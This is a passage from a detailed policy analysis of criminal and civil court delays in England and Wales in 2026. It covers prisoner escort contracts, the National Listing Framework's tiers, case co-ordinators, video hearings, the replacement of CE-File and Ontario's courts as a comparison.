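The reports from Winchester suggest that the road may not be the main problem. Winchester Crown Court had 14 reports, more than any other Crown Court except the Old Bailey, even though Winchester prison is only about half a mile away. Some of the defendants will have come from other prisons, but Winchester prison also had 14 reports, the third-highest total of any named prison.

### Changing the contract, or making fewer journeys

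The Bar Council wants the ministry to revise the contract to ensure that defendants reach the dock on time. It also wants officials to judge the service by delays to cases, because published figures now show only cancelled trials. A contractor that had to pay for every late start would have more reason to employ spare drivers and dock officers. But it would also want protection from delays that the prison caused, and would probably charge more for the risk.

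Staffing may be the more urgent problem. In an April 2026 GMB union survey of Serco's escort staff in the East of England, 93 per cent said that courts and van depots had too few staff and vans, and 87 per cent were looking for another job. The union has an interest in the result because it wants the state to run the service, but its members are well placed to know whether there are enough vans.

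The ministry awarded the contracts in 2019. They last ten years, according to Coates's *Head of PECS Introduction to the Contract User Guide*. Ministers can therefore either negotiate changes now or wait until around the end of the decade for a new contract.

Bus lanes also do little for prisoners held far from court. Leveson blames delivery problems partly on the number of prisoners held a long way from the court trying them, a result of the growing prison population. A GEOAmey manager in Manchester said 300 to 400 of the 7,300 people the company moved in one month were outside the normal pairing of prisons and courts, some of them from Birmingham, Yorkshire and the north-east. A van crossing the Pennines gains very little from a bus lane in the last two miles. Holding those prisoners nearer would help more, but full prisons have few places to swap, and new prisons take years to build.

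Ministers reply that the delays have causes across the system. When an MP asked how the government would make sure Serco delivered prisoners to Bournemouth's courts on time, Richards answered that the delays there often came from elsewhere in criminal justice, according to Westminster Brief's *Contracted Prisoner Escort Services*. This is partly a defence of Serco, but it fits what barristers and drivers describe. It is also the argument for the oversight body that Lammy announced, which the courts minister and the prisons minister will chair together. Neither minister can fix the whole journey alone, because separate agencies of one department run the prisons and the courts, and the contractor works between them.

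In his written statement to Parliament, Lammy also promised that the agencies would share more data and that officials would monitor their performance more closely. The new body would be most useful if it published how many minutes are lost at each stage for each prison and court. By early December it had published no such figures, and there was little public evidence of what it had done.

Leveson thought the fundamental problem was the number of journeys. The GEOAmey manager similarly said that a significant part of the contract was based on the expectation that video links would reduce the number of people the company had to move, but that month's total was well above the level in the contract.

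In October 2026 the government put £17.4 million into a pilot that should remove some of these journeys. According to the Ministry of Justice, people the police have charged and kept in custody in at least four police force areas will have their first court hearing by video from the police station. At present a van takes them from the police cell to a magistrates' court, and then to prison if the court does not release them. Under the pilot, only those the court sends to prison will need a van, which can take them there directly from the police station.

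Most of GEOAmey's work in Manchester is collecting people from police stations, so this could free many vans, cells and officers. Crown Court defendants would get from prison to trial faster only if the contractor used the freed staff on those runs, and some may be needed at the police stations instead. According to a summary by the criminal justice writer Russell Webster, Leveson's own proposal was for the escort contractors to manage the video hearings there.

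## Scheduling and preparing the other cases: the listing framework, case co-ordinators and video hearings

Even if every prisoner arrived on time, many trials would still not start on the planned day, because the court had booked another trial for the same room or one side was not ready. Since 1 October 2026, judges have had a National Listing Framework for scheduling criminal cases and new guidance on video hearings. The government is also paying for case co-ordinators, who try to resolve problems before the trial date. These measures cover ordinary cases in every Crown Court, so they could affect far more trials than blitz courts or bus lanes.

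### Why courts book more trials than they can hear

Until October, each Crown Court centre largely scheduled trials in its own way, under its senior judge, the resident judge. In his written statement to Parliament, Lammy called this "local listing on pen and paper". Courts also measured the length of trials differently. The Greater Manchester Crown Courts' March 2026 protocol, for example, counted only the time until the jury retired to consider its verdict, whereas the new national rules include deliberations.

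Some trials had a fixed date. Others went into a "warned list", from which the court could call them at short notice during a set period. A "floater" had a date but no courtroom, so everyone came to court and waited for a room to become free. A "backer" waited behind another trial in the same room. Leveson's *Review of Efficiency in Criminal Proceedings* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2015) had already examined these practices and what courts would need to book one trial at a time.

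Courts overbook because they do not know which trials will go ahead. In late 2025, 42 per cent of listed trials began as planned and overbooking prevented about another 7 per cent from starting, so roughly half were probably ready on the day. The table is based on the assumptions that each trial has an even chance of being ready, regardless of the others, and that a courtroom can start only one.

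| Trials booked for one courtroom | Chance that a trial starts there | Chance that the court sends away at least one trial that was ready |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | None |
| Two | 75% | 25% |
| Three | 88% | 50% |

Booking a second trial makes the courtroom much more likely to be used, but on one day in four the court sends home witnesses who were ready to give evidence. Booking a third adds less benefit and causes more disruption. If three-quarters of trials were ready, the court could book one at a time and use the courtroom as often as it now does by booking two. Better preparation would therefore let courts overbook less without leaving courtrooms empty.

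The Court of Appeal has also criticised the old practices. In *R v PBN & Ors*, it blamed the listing system more than the CPS for what had gone wrong, according to CaseMine's commentary on the judgment.

### How the framework ranks cases

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026) contains the framework's rules and binds every criminal court. Judges must prioritise cases by the "human impact of delay", meaning its effect on the people involved and on the fairness of the trial. They consider how serious the offence is, whether the defendant is in custody, whether anyone involved is a child or vulnerable, and whether delay will harm someone's recovery or weaken the evidence. Efficient use of courtrooms and the availability of a particular barrister come second.

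At the first Crown Court hearing, the judge puts each case that needs a trial into one of seven tiers.

| Tier | Cases | Usual listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any death, or a highly vulnerable person on whom delay would have an exceptional impact | Fixed date |
| 2 | Evidence that depends on the memory of ordinary witnesses or could deteriorate, a witness from abroad, disputed expert evidence, or a trial of more than five days, among others | Fixed date |
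| 3 | Other cases with ordinary witnesses | Flexible date |
| 4 | Mainly police or documentary evidence, or a case suited to a short trial | Flexible date |
| 5–7 | Cases for a High Court judge, terrorism cases and economic crime cases | Fixed date |

A fixed date means the court is highly confident of having a judge and courtroom that day. A flexible date means the court reasonably expects to start the trial within a period of no more than a week. Where practicable, the court should name the exact day at least two weeks before that period begins.

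The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 is unclear. Nearly all ordinary witnesses rely on memory, and under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Guidance on Listing Decisions at the Plea and Trial Preparation Hearing* (2026), a case needs to meet only one of the Tier 2 criteria. Read literally, that would leave few cases in Tier 3. But the Practice Direction reserves Tier 3 for cases with ordinary witnesses where delay does less harm, so judges still have to assess the harm. Two courts could easily place similar assault cases in different tiers, even though the framework was meant to reduce such inconsistency.

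If most cases with ordinary witnesses end up in Tier 2, the tiers will do little to help courts choose which of those cases to hear first. The tiers also have no maximum wait, so a court can follow every rule and still offer a Tier 2 trial in 2029 if it has no earlier date.

The framework will change the existing queue only gradually. Judges consider assigning an older case to a tier when it next comes before them, and its trial date normally stays the same. Each of the 77 Crown Court centres must also publish a local plan showing how it divides its time between types of work. Drafts are due by 1 April 2027 and final plans by 1 July. The Judiciary of England and Wales published the template for these plans only on the day the framework took effect.

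Resident judges can still list some cases earlier than their tier would suggest. They can use a "Short Trial Court", the framework's closest equivalent to a blitz court, for short cases that are likely to end without a full trial. They can also set aside time for "Review Courts" to check whether selected old cases are ready and have the right priority.

### An invented trial, from first hearing to courtroom

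Suppose a man on bail denies robbing a student outside a shop. The prosecution has clear CCTV and two witnesses, the student and a shop worker who saw the struggle. At the first Crown Court hearing, in November 2026, the lawyers estimate that the trial will take three days. The judge puts the case in Tier 3 because he thinks the CCTV makes it less dependent on memory, though another judge might have chosen Tier 2. He gives it a flexible date in the week of Monday 4 October 2027.

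On 6 September 2027, four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes its advance list. It has booked the robbery and a drugs trial for the same courtroom. The lawyers now have about a week to report problems.

Court staff hold a case progression meeting in the week of 13 September. The CPS and the Witness Care Unit, which keeps in touch with witnesses, must take part or send information about each case. The defence can also send information, but attends only if the court allows it. Both sides in the robbery have filed certificates saying they are ready, but the Witness Care Unit then reports that the shop worker has moved to Spain.

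A witness who has to travel from abroad can move a case into Tier 2, so the staff refer it to a judge, because they cannot change the tier themselves even if both sides agree. The judge moves the case up and fixes the trial for Tuesday 5 October. The prosecutor, who alone decides when to call the witnesses, can now tell the shop worker which day to come. The prosecutor also thinks the drugs defendant may plead guilty, but under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Case Progression Meetings* (2026), staff should not treat the plea as certain without reliable information.

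The firm list comes out on 20 September, two weeks before the trial week. On Monday 4 October, the court should publish a draft of the next day's list by noon and the final version by 3.30 p.m.

If a murder trial overruns and needs the courtroom, it does not automatically displace the robbery trial because it is in a higher tier. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) says that a judge must weigh the effect of delay in both cases. If there is no court time for the robbery that week, staff can no longer just choose another date. The case has to go back to a judge, who considers giving it higher priority. The student would get a better explanation and perhaps an earlier second date, but would still have to wait because the rules do not provide another courtroom.

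### Trials without a fixed date

Groups that support complainants have long objected to floating trials, because a complainant may prepare for months, wait all day at court and go home without giving evidence. Sackman said the framework would prioritise rape cases and reduce last-minute changes, according to the New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026).

The framework largely meets the objection in rape cases. Cases involving sexual offences ordinarily belong in Tier 2 and should therefore have a fixed date. A court cannot lower a case's priority just because it has already recorded the complainant's cross-examination, as some courts might otherwise have done.

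However, a judge can put a sexual offence case in Tier 3 or 4 if the evidence is mainly digital or documentary, or if delay is unlikely to do the complainant or other witnesses much harm. A judge can also choose a flexible date if it would bring the trial forward substantially, which some complainants might prefer. If the court may not reach a trial on its fixed date, it must consider holding a hearing to review the date, and should not keep the date if doing so would seriously harm the people involved.

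For other complainants the change is smaller. The framework bans the words "floater" and "backer", but a court can still list a flexible trial to follow a fixed one in the same room, which is much like an old backer. An assault victim in Tier 3, for example, may still come to court on Monday and not give evidence until Thursday. But the wait should now last no more than a week, and the court must tell the parties what kind of listing they have.

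### What Leveson wanted, and what Liverpool does

Leveson asked for common terms, common principles and a complete list of factors, each with an "objective weighting". He wanted the scheme to be easy to turn into software. The framework has the common terms and principles but no weights, and its list of factors is open-ended because the last item is "any other circumstance" that increases the impact of delay.

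With weights, a court might give a case three points because the defendant is in custody and two because a witness is a child. Two courts would then rank the same case the same way, and anyone could check the result. But fixed points could also put a child's case ahead of an adult's when the child has waited two months and the adult four years. Adding points for longer waits would help in that example, though no formula could cover every case. The judges did not explain why they left the weights out. The tiers are a cruder compromise, since they sort cases into groups without ranking the cases inside each group.

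Leveson also wanted every Crown Court to adopt Liverpool's final review hearings, subject to a robust evaluation. Liverpool Crown Court's *Consolidated Guidance Note* (2025) describes two checks. About two months before a trial, a senior prosecutor reviews the file to see whether the case could end without one. Later, usually more than a week before the trial week, a judge reads the papers and calls a hearing if the case might settle or is not ready. The defendant must attend, and the court tries to get the trial barristers to attend too. Final review hearings do not cover rape and other serious sexual offences, complex fraud or cases involving a death.

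At the hearing, the defendant can ask what sentence a guilty plea would bring and then plead guilty. A case progression meeting cannot end a case this way, because no judge or defendant is there. But it uses no courtroom time and does not take barristers away from other trials. The Judiciary of England and Wales responded to Leveson's recommendation in July by describing the new meetings, and did not commit itself to copying Liverpool.

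The judges knew Liverpool's system well. Andrew Menary, the senior judge there, led the judiciary's work on putting the framework into practice, according to the Institute of Barristers' Clerks' *The new criminal practice direction on listing criminal remote participation guidance*. Liverpool's system may be hard to copy. The area has one police service, one court centre and one CPS area, as the University of Kent's law blog points out, so fewer people have to agree. Liverpool's guidance gives no figures for how many trials the hearings save, so it is hard to say whether the cheaper meeting is a good substitute.

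The AI-assisted listing software that Leveson had in mind is at an earlier stage. The tool, J-AI, is based on technology the NHS uses to cut waiting times, the New Law Journal reported. It estimates trial lengths to help listing officers decide how many cases to book. HMCTS had begun pilots at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts by February 2026. Baroness Carr told a conference that such tools could help predict which trials will overrun or fail to go ahead, and might later identify priority cases, but that judges would keep making the decisions, according to the Law Gazette. Sackman tried the tool and called it "seriously exciting". No results from either court appeared to have been published by early December. The most useful result would be a comparison of the tool's estimates with those of the lawyers and listing officers.

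### What case co-ordinators can do

A case progression meeting only helps if somebody follows up on the problems raised there. If the prosecution has not sent the defence a phone report, for example, a case co-ordinator can find out who has it, agree a delivery date and check that it arrives. Lammy wanted these staff to have delegated judicial powers so that judges would not have to handle every routine request.

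Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), staff can exercise only the judicial functions delegated to them in a formal scheme. They do not decide tiers. Judges normally settle disputes about readiness and decide whether to take a trial out of the list. A listing officer can move a trial date if both sides agree, but only in circumstances the resident judge has approved and without undue delay.

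Lammy said the government was building on a recent pilot of the co-ordinator role. He gave no results from it, and neither did the Ministry of Justice in October, when it announced up to £5 million to put co-ordinators in every Crown Court. There is therefore no public evidence of how many trials the pilot saved or whether it freed much of the judges' time.

Divided equally, £5 million would give each court centre about £65,000, enough to employ one or perhaps two people for a year. Large courts will presumably get more. About 180 trials were ineffective in the last quarter of 2025 because the prosecution was not ready, a rate of some 730 a year. If co-ordinators prevented half of these, about 365 more trials a year could go ahead on time. Each would cost under £14,000 if the money covers one year. That would probably be good value, but the figure of half is only a guess.

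Barristers worry about losing the conversations between their clerks and listing officers. The Criminal Bar Association argued in *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) that listing works best with them, because clerks know which barrister could take over a case and would be acceptable to the solicitor. The judges' guidance on case progression meetings favours a published contact route over informal contact, because informal contact leaves no record and excludes people who do not know whom to call. Both points are reasonable, and a court could address both by letting staff telephone a clerk and then record what they agreed, provided that other lawyers could reach the staff just as easily.

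### Moving cases to courts with more room

Waits differ greatly between courts, so moving a case to another court can help more than rearranging one court's diary. England and Wales has six court regions, called circuits. Within a circuit, listing staff at the two courts can now agree to transfer a Tier 3 or 4 case themselves, unless it involves one of the gravest offences. The resident judges of both courts must approve the transfer of a Tier 1 or 2 case, and most transfers between circuits.

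Leveson had asked for this last change so that moving a case between circuits would no longer need the agreement of more senior judges and HMCTS directors. The framework keeps that requirement for trials for the most serious offences. Courts can also pool their capacity and schedule cases as a region.

Manchester and Liverpool are in the same circuit, but the average wait for trial is about five months longer in Manchester. Moving trials to Liverpool would help some Manchester defendants and witnesses, but only until Liverpool's queue grew. They would also have to travel further, so courts must consider travel, accessibility and vulnerability before moving a case. Transfers reduce the national backlog only if the receiving court has hearing time that would otherwise go unused.

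The Ministry of Justice says judges can also take on cases digitally from courts hundreds of miles away. This is mainly useful for hearings without a jury, because judges may attend a trial by video only in exceptional cases. For example, a judge in Cardiff could hear a legal argument in a London case while the London judge starts a trial, and the parties would not have to travel to Cardiff.

### Which hearings take place by video

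The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Live Links in Criminal Courts* (2026) gives a normal arrangement for each type of hearing. The arrangements for adults in the Crown Court who do not need an interpreter are as follows.

| Hearing | Defendant in custody | Defendant on bail who has to attend | Prosecution advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing, to take a plea and prepare for trial | In person | In person | In person |
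| Other hearings before trial | Video | In person | Video |
| Trial | In person | In person | In person |
| Sentencing, no victim expected in person | Video | In person | Video |
| Sentencing, victim expected | In person | In person | In person |
| Confiscation of assets | Video | In person | Video |

The defence advocate normally attends in the same way as the client, in person or by video. Ordinary witnesses come to court for a trial, but police officers, professional witnesses and expert witnesses may give minor or undisputed evidence by video. The judges were more cautious than Leveson, who had wanted video to be the default for all police and professional witnesses unless the judge required them to attend in person.

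The judge decides in every case whether people attend by video or in person. Where video is normal, nobody has to apply for it, but either side can ask for a hearing in person. Where attendance in person is normal, anyone who wants to use video must apply in advance and give reasons, and administrative convenience alone is not enough.

Lammy promised a "remote first" principle, but judges kept the first Crown Court hearing in person because they have found that it encourages lawyers to talk and cases to settle early. A court can still hold that hearing by video if attending in person is impracticable and the defendant can speak to a lawyer confidentially before and after. A court with unreliable prison transport could use this exception often.

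Russell Webster expected Leveson's proposals for more video to be controversial because of the "many current failings of remote hearings". The government is paying for better equipment, and under the guidance judges should not order a video link unless it works and is reliable. Courts must test a link before a witness uses it. These rules should prevent some bad hearings, but the court will still lose its slot if a link fails on the morning of the hearing.

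Access to lawyers is harder to fix. The guidance says that 15 minutes before a hearing will rarely be enough if the case is complex or the defendant may plead guilty, and that lawyers should have done the main work in an earlier conference. But barristers have complained that they aren't paid for these conferences, and prisons need enough private video rooms for them. In July the judges said work to improve access to the conferences was still under way.

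Whether a video hearing is fair depends largely on the defendant. Someone with a learning difficulty may follow less on a screen, while another defendant may cope better without hours in a van. The guidance therefore requires courts to assess vulnerable defendants individually, and normally to bring children and people who need interpreters to court. It also allows a defendant to attend a trial by video if bringing them to court is difficult and they can still take part effectively. The judge has to give reasons, which should make it harder for courts to use video just because a prison van is late.

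## The new digital system for the High Court

The High Court hears civil cases, so its new digital system will not reduce the Crown Court backlog. At most, it might free a little time for High Court judges, who also try some of the most serious Crown Court cases. The system is separate from J-AI, the tool for scheduling criminal trials. By early December 2026 it had a budget of more than £20 million, but HMCTS had not announced a supplier or a launch date.

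### Civil claims and the trade in legal services

In a civil case, one person, company or public body sues another, usually for money, and a judge normally decides alone. Most claims go to the County Court. It deals with over 1.7 million cases a year, according to a letter to MPs from Goodwin, then chief executive of HMCTS. Its cases include unpaid bills, injuries and landlords' attempts to recover their property. Most end without a trial, often because the defendant pays or never replies.

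The High Court takes the larger and harder disputes. A money claim generally has to be worth more than £100,000 to start there. Its Business and Property Courts deal with company, contract, shipping and construction cases, and many of the parties come from abroad.

Foreign companies often agree in their contracts that the English courts will settle any dispute. If they later sue each other in London, the fees they pay English lawyers count as British exports. Lammy's written statement, published by UK Parliament, therefore presented the new system as a way to keep the country attractive for international disputes. Sir Richard Broadbent, who chairs the HMCTS board, made the same argument in HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

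Lammy did not estimate how much of this trade depends on court software. The surplus he quoted covers all legal services, including advice on deals that never lead to a lawsuit. Companies probably choose a court mainly for its judges and its law. A good filing system is unlikely to attract many of them, though one that kept failing might drive some away.

### Replacing CE-File

High Court lawyers already file documents electronically through CE-File. Thomson Reuters (2014) announced that HMCTS had chosen its software for the Rolls Building, which houses London's business courts. CE-File has since spread to the Administrative Court, the civil side of the Court of Appeal and High Court offices in other cities.

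The current contract, also with Thomson Reuters, is worth between £9.6 million and £13.0 million, according to the Ministry of Justice (2024). It runs until May 2027, and HMCTS can extend it to May 2028. At about £3.3 million a year, £20 million would pay for roughly six more years of CE-File. The government has not said how it will divide the £20 million between building the new system, moving the old files and running it.

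Officials have said little in public about what is wrong with CE-File. In March 2025 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, told MPs that it would need replacing in three or four years, according to Legal Futures' *MR* (2025). HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair’s Summary* (2025) lists the replacement's aims, which give some idea of the problems: a modern system for staff, judges and outside users, compliance with current standards, and a better public search.

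HMCTS also wants to change working practices as little as possible. That makes sense for courts with thousands of live cases, but it limits the savings, because those practices cause some of the wasted time.

The public search has become more important since January 2026, when a two-year pilot began in a few courts within the High Court. Teacher Stern's *New year new procedures* explains that the pilot makes it easier for people outside a case to get certain documents from it through CE-File. If the judges keep the scheme, the new system will have to support it.

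In December 2025 HMCTS was still gathering requirements and had not decided whether to build the system or buy one. A year later there was no public sign of a tender. Work may have continued unannounced, but HMCTS will almost certainly have to extend the current contract, since May 2027 is only five months away. An extension would leave it about 18 months to choose a system, test it and transfer the live cases.

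CE-File took much longer to spread. Dates in the court rules suggest that it reached the business courts outside London in February 2019 and the regional offices of the King's Bench Division in July 2021, seven years after HMCTS chose the software. Its replacement should spread faster because lawyers are already used to filing online. But if the new system is late, the ministry will need another deal with Thomson Reuters and will have little bargaining power.

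### One claim, from issue to order

Suppose a manufacturer delivers machines to a customer, is never paid, and sues for £400,000. Both companies have solicitors, who must use CE-File. The table shows how the claim proceeds under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 5C*, the rules for CE-File in force since October 2025.

| Stage | What happens now | Where time can go |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The manufacturer's solicitor uploads the claim form and pays the fee. A court officer accepts or rejects it. | Waiting for the officer, and starting again after a rejection |
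| Service | The solicitor downloads the sealed claim and sends it to the customer. | Sending a document outside the system that already holds it |
| Defence | The customer's solicitor uploads the defence, and an officer checks it. | A second wait for an officer |
| Directions | The judge sets a timetable for evidence and the trial. | Waiting for a judge, then for both sides to prepare |
| Hearing bundle | The lawyers put together the documents that the judge will need. | Collecting and numbering documents that are often already in CE-File |
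| Order | A solicitor may upload a draft in Word. The court seals the final order. | Correcting the draft, then sending the order to the other side |

If the manufacturer's solicitor leaves a page out of the claim form, the officer can reject it, so the court does not issue the claim. The corrected form gets a new filing date, which may be too late if the solicitor first filed on the last day allowed for suing. Software could catch some mistakes, such as a wrong fee or an empty box, before the solicitor submits the form.

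If the customer had no solicitor, it could send its defence on paper. Court staff would scan it, add it to CE-File and normally destroy the paper copy. They also upload documents that arrive by email. A new system can't remove this work unless everyone files online, which would exclude some people who represent themselves.

If hearing bundles arrive on paper or by email, staff do not add them to CE-File, so the judge may have to work from two sets of documents. CE-File limits each document to 100 megabytes, so lawyers may have to split larger ones. HMCTS has planned software that generates trial bundles automatically for some County Court cases, according to Kennedys' *The UK Damages Claims Portal*. In a dispute with thousands of pages of evidence, such software could save the lawyers days of work, though it would save the court much less.

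The electronic file also closes to new documents from either side if a judge transfers the claim to a court without CE-File, such as the County Court. A link between the two courts' systems would prevent this, but HMCTS has not said whether CE-File's replacement will have one.

Better software could therefore remove several short delays from this claim, but it would do little to shorten the months in which the two sides exchange evidence or the wait for a judge who is free for a long trial.

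### Are online cases three times quicker?

Lammy justified the investment by saying that cases progress "three times quicker through their early stages" on the existing online County Court services, one for claims for a fixed sum of money and one for damages. The comparison for money claims comes from two 2025 government publications, *Fact sheet* and *Modern justice for all*.

| Stage of a money claim | Online | Paper or other older routes |
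|---|---|---|
| Issue to directions order, 2023 | 9.2 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Issue to directions order, figure published in March 2025 | Just over 8 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Receipt to first hearing | 44 weeks | 53 weeks |

The claim is accurate up to the directions order, which sets out how the court will deal with a disputed case. Online cases reach that order about 20 weeks sooner than paper cases, but they reach the first hearing only 9 weeks, or 17 per cent, sooner. They seem to lose more than half of their lead, probably because online and paper cases wait for the same judges and courtrooms. This estimate is rough because many claims settle before a hearing, so the averages at the two stages cover different cases.

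For damages claims, the comparison ends even earlier, at the defence stage. HMCTS slides from 2023, published by the Council of Europe, show online claims reaching that stage three times faster than the others. Before the reform, lawyers had to start these claims by post, so much of the gain probably comes from no longer waiting for letters to arrive and for staff to process them.

Simpler cases probably explain part of the difference too. The best evidence is the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025), by the consultancy Frontier Economics and the research company IFF Research. At the time of the study, people without lawyers could use the money claims service only for claims of up to £10,000, and lawyers could use it only for claims of up to £25,000. The service excluded claims against government departments and claims on someone else's behalf. A case that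 became too complicated for the software usually went back to paper.

In the second half of 2021, about 30 per cent of the claims started on paper or on an older website were eligible for the new service. Most cases on the older routes were therefore of a different kind. A fairer test would compare online claims with the eligible 30 per cent, matched by value and by whether the defendant disputed the claim.

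The evaluators could not run that test because their data contained no paper cases. They followed more than 330,000 online claims from 2017 to 2022, all without lawyers at the start, and found that the time to reach the main outcomes fell. But HMCTS had also taken on more staff over those years. The evaluators found mixed evidence of a "moderate contribution" from the digital service.

HMCTS also now lets legal advisers give directions in disputed online claims of up to £1,000, which only judges could do before. This probably saves a good deal of time, but letting advisers give directions on paper might have saved some of it too.

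The online services have probably made simple claims faster, though by less than the headline figure. That figure is a poor guide to the High Court, because cases there are rarely simple and lawyers stopped filing most documents on paper years ago.

### What happened to the last reform

In 2016 HMCTS began a programme to digitise the courts, which it planned to finish in four years. It soon extended the schedule to six years, then postponed the end three more times, and closed the programme in March 2025. Vos told MPs that only 23 per cent of civil cases were then digital from start to finish, which he called "very disappointing".

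HMCTS had given a figure of 61 per cent, but it was counting judges' tasks, so a three-day trial about a boundary counted the same as a two-minute online application. Vos said the statistic "does not really mean anything".

The plan also shrank from the single digital system that judges had expected for all courts and tribunals. By 2025 the County Court was using paper, an old system called CaseMan, the new system and local scanning at once. Vos thought it unlikely that the County Court's system could expand to replace CE-File, which is partly why the High Court now needs its own project.

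Vos believed the programme had underestimated how much civil cases differ. Digitising possession claims and bulk claims, which large creditors make by the thousand, would bring the digital share to between 80 and 90 per cent. But bulk claims rarely reach a judge, and most of the cases that judges hear are in the complex remainder. Much of the High Court's work is similarly complex, so its project starts with the part that proved hardest in the last programme.

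Frontier Economics' *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many* reports that fully digital services brought the clearest benefits. Partly digital systems can create extra work. Staff on the money claims service, for example, duplicated tasks when cases moved back to the old system. More than a third of the lawyers surveyed preferred the old services, and judges thought errors were more common in the new system. Judges, staff and lawyers all found errors harder to correct, but they agreed that documents were less likely to go missing.

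The £50 million for the County Court is largely for finishing this work. Spread over three years, it comes to about £10 for each case the court receives. Goodwin told MPs in May 2026 that HMCTS aimed to make "core County Court work" digital from start to finish by the end of the spending review period (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). This includes the most common ways of enforcing a judgment, but digital services for the other ways depend on future funding.

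Parts of the new digital system are already in use. Between December 2025 and April 2026 HMCTS replaced paper files in the civil courts with an electronic file-sharing system, so call-centre staff can now see what has happened in a case. In late September digital possession claims began in three county courts (Hilborne, 2026, *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live*). The county court needs the help. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Rose, 2026) reports that it received more claims in the second quarter of 2026 than in any quarter since the figures began in 2009. Legal Futures' *Don’t be fooled by the civil court statistics* (2026) argues that faster early stages hide waits of more than a year.

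HMCTS says it has learned from the earlier programme and now tests new services in a few courts first. One example is its service for private family cases, such as disputes between separated parents, which in December 2025 it planned to introduce nationally during 2026. By March technical problems had delayed the earliest start to May or June, and according to the annual report in July, HMCTS had paused the launch to make improvements. The delay is better than giving every family court a faulty system.

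The High Court project also has to compete with others for attention. HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026) reports nearly 30 major projects, with a total cost of about £2 billion. The Ministry of Justice wants to replace the scheduling software linked to its civil, family and tribunal systems by July 2028, only two months after the latest date the CE-File contract can end. The High Court project could also grow, since Vos suggested using the new system for complex County Court claims such as boundary disputes.

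The first good sign would be a launch date well before May 2028, with a trial run in one court. After that, HMCTS could publish how long officers take to accept a document, how many they reject and how often the system fails. It should also compare the time from issue to final order for claims of the same type and size, because time saved in the early stages can be lost by the hearing. This requires the same figures for CE-File, and HMCTS would have to collect them before it switches that system off.

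## The Ontario Court of Justice as a model

Lammy began his February speech with the Toronto courthouse of the Ontario Court of Justice. He called it "digital by design" and "purposefully paperless", praised its judge-only trials for "quick and fair justice", and concluded that "above all, it works". But Ontario's figures give little sign that its criminal courts are quicker overall than those of England and Wales. Ontario does avoid trial dates four years away, mainly because of a legal deadline that Lammy left out of his description. Judge-only trials, the feature he most wanted to copy, are no longer in most of the government's plans.

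### The courthouse in Toronto

A Law Gazette reporter, John Hyde, had toured the building the autumn before Lammy's visit and admitted to some envy. The building opened in 2023 and has 63 courtrooms on 17 floors, ten rooms for settlement talks, and screens where visitors can look up their hearing. People who need legal aid take a numbered ticket. Several lawyers complained to Hyde that the colours were too bright and the lifts too slow.

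The project took five years, cost about £518 million, or roughly £8 million per courtroom, and replaced six older criminal courthouses. London's new flagship court, due to open in 2027, will cost £600 million and have 18 courtrooms, or £33 million each, though the sites and buildings are too different for a close comparison. A private company borrowed the money for the Toronto courthouse, and Ontario pays its financing costs under a 34-year agreement. Britain stopped signing similar deals in 2018, after years of criticism of their long-term cost.

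One large building probably helps in ways that have little to do with technology. If a trial collapses, the judge may be able to take another in the same building, and prison vans have one destination instead of six. But most of the court's work happens elsewhere. Its chief justice, Nicklas (2024), said in *2024 Opening of the Courts Speech* that it schedules cases into 680 courtrooms and, in northern Ontario, sits in veterans' halls and hockey arenas.

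The word "paperless" also partly described a goal. Ontario is replacing several disconnected systems with a single digital platform for its courts. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Progressing in the Public Interest*, the platform already handles family and civil cases in Toronto but will not reach the city's criminal cases until 2027. The rest of the province will follow, region by region.

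Ontario has more experience with video. The Ontario Court of Justice kept the Zoom hearings it began in the pandemic, mainly for the early stages of a case. When it published the links, people joined to make racist comments and show disturbing images. *Opening of the Courts* (Nicklas, 2025) explained that staff now check who is asking to join. Any court that moves public hearings online has to be ready for such disruption.

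### A court that never uses juries

The Ontario Court of Justice handles about 98 per cent of the province's criminal work. The Superior Court of Justice tries most of the gravest crimes, including murder, with or without a jury. The court Lammy visited is therefore closest to England's magistrates' courts, which also handle nearly all criminal cases and sit without juries. Lammy was comparing a mostly lower-level court with the Crown Court, where England's longest delays are.

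The Ontario Court of Justice differs from the magistrates' courts in important ways. Professional judges hear its trials, and they try more serious cases than magistrates do, including many sexual assaults. The number of sexual assault trials there rose by more than 60 per cent in five years.

Many defendants facing a serious charge in Ontario have also chosen to be tried without a jury. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives defendants the right to a jury if the maximum sentence is five years or more, although prosecutors can often proceed with a less serious form of the offence that carries a lower maximum. Lammy's plan would have taken the decision about whether to have a jury away from the defendant.

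Nicklas put the number of criminal cases at 250,000 a year, with 319 judges to hear the pleas and trials. That is nearly 800 cases per judge, so the great majority must end without a trial, and not having a jury saves no time in those cases.

### The deadline that ends prosecutions

In *R v Jordan* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada set time limits for criminal cases. A case in a provincial court, such as the Ontario Court of Justice, should finish within 18 months of the charge. The limit is 30 months in a superior court, or in a provincial court after a preliminary inquiry, which is a hearing to test whether the evidence justifies a trial.

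Judges presume that any longer delay is unreasonable. The case can continue if the prosecution proves exceptional circumstances, such as a medical emergency or unusual complexity. Otherwise the judge "stays" the charges, which ends the case without a verdict. Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal court case indicators related to the Jordan timelines, 2016/2017 to 2023/2024* (2026) sets out these rules.

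England and Wales have no such ceiling. A trial there can slip from 2027 to 2029 without the prosecution automatically losing the case, though the delay harms both the complainant and the defendant. In Ontario the prosecutor knows roughly when the case will be lost to delay, and the court has to plan backwards from that date.

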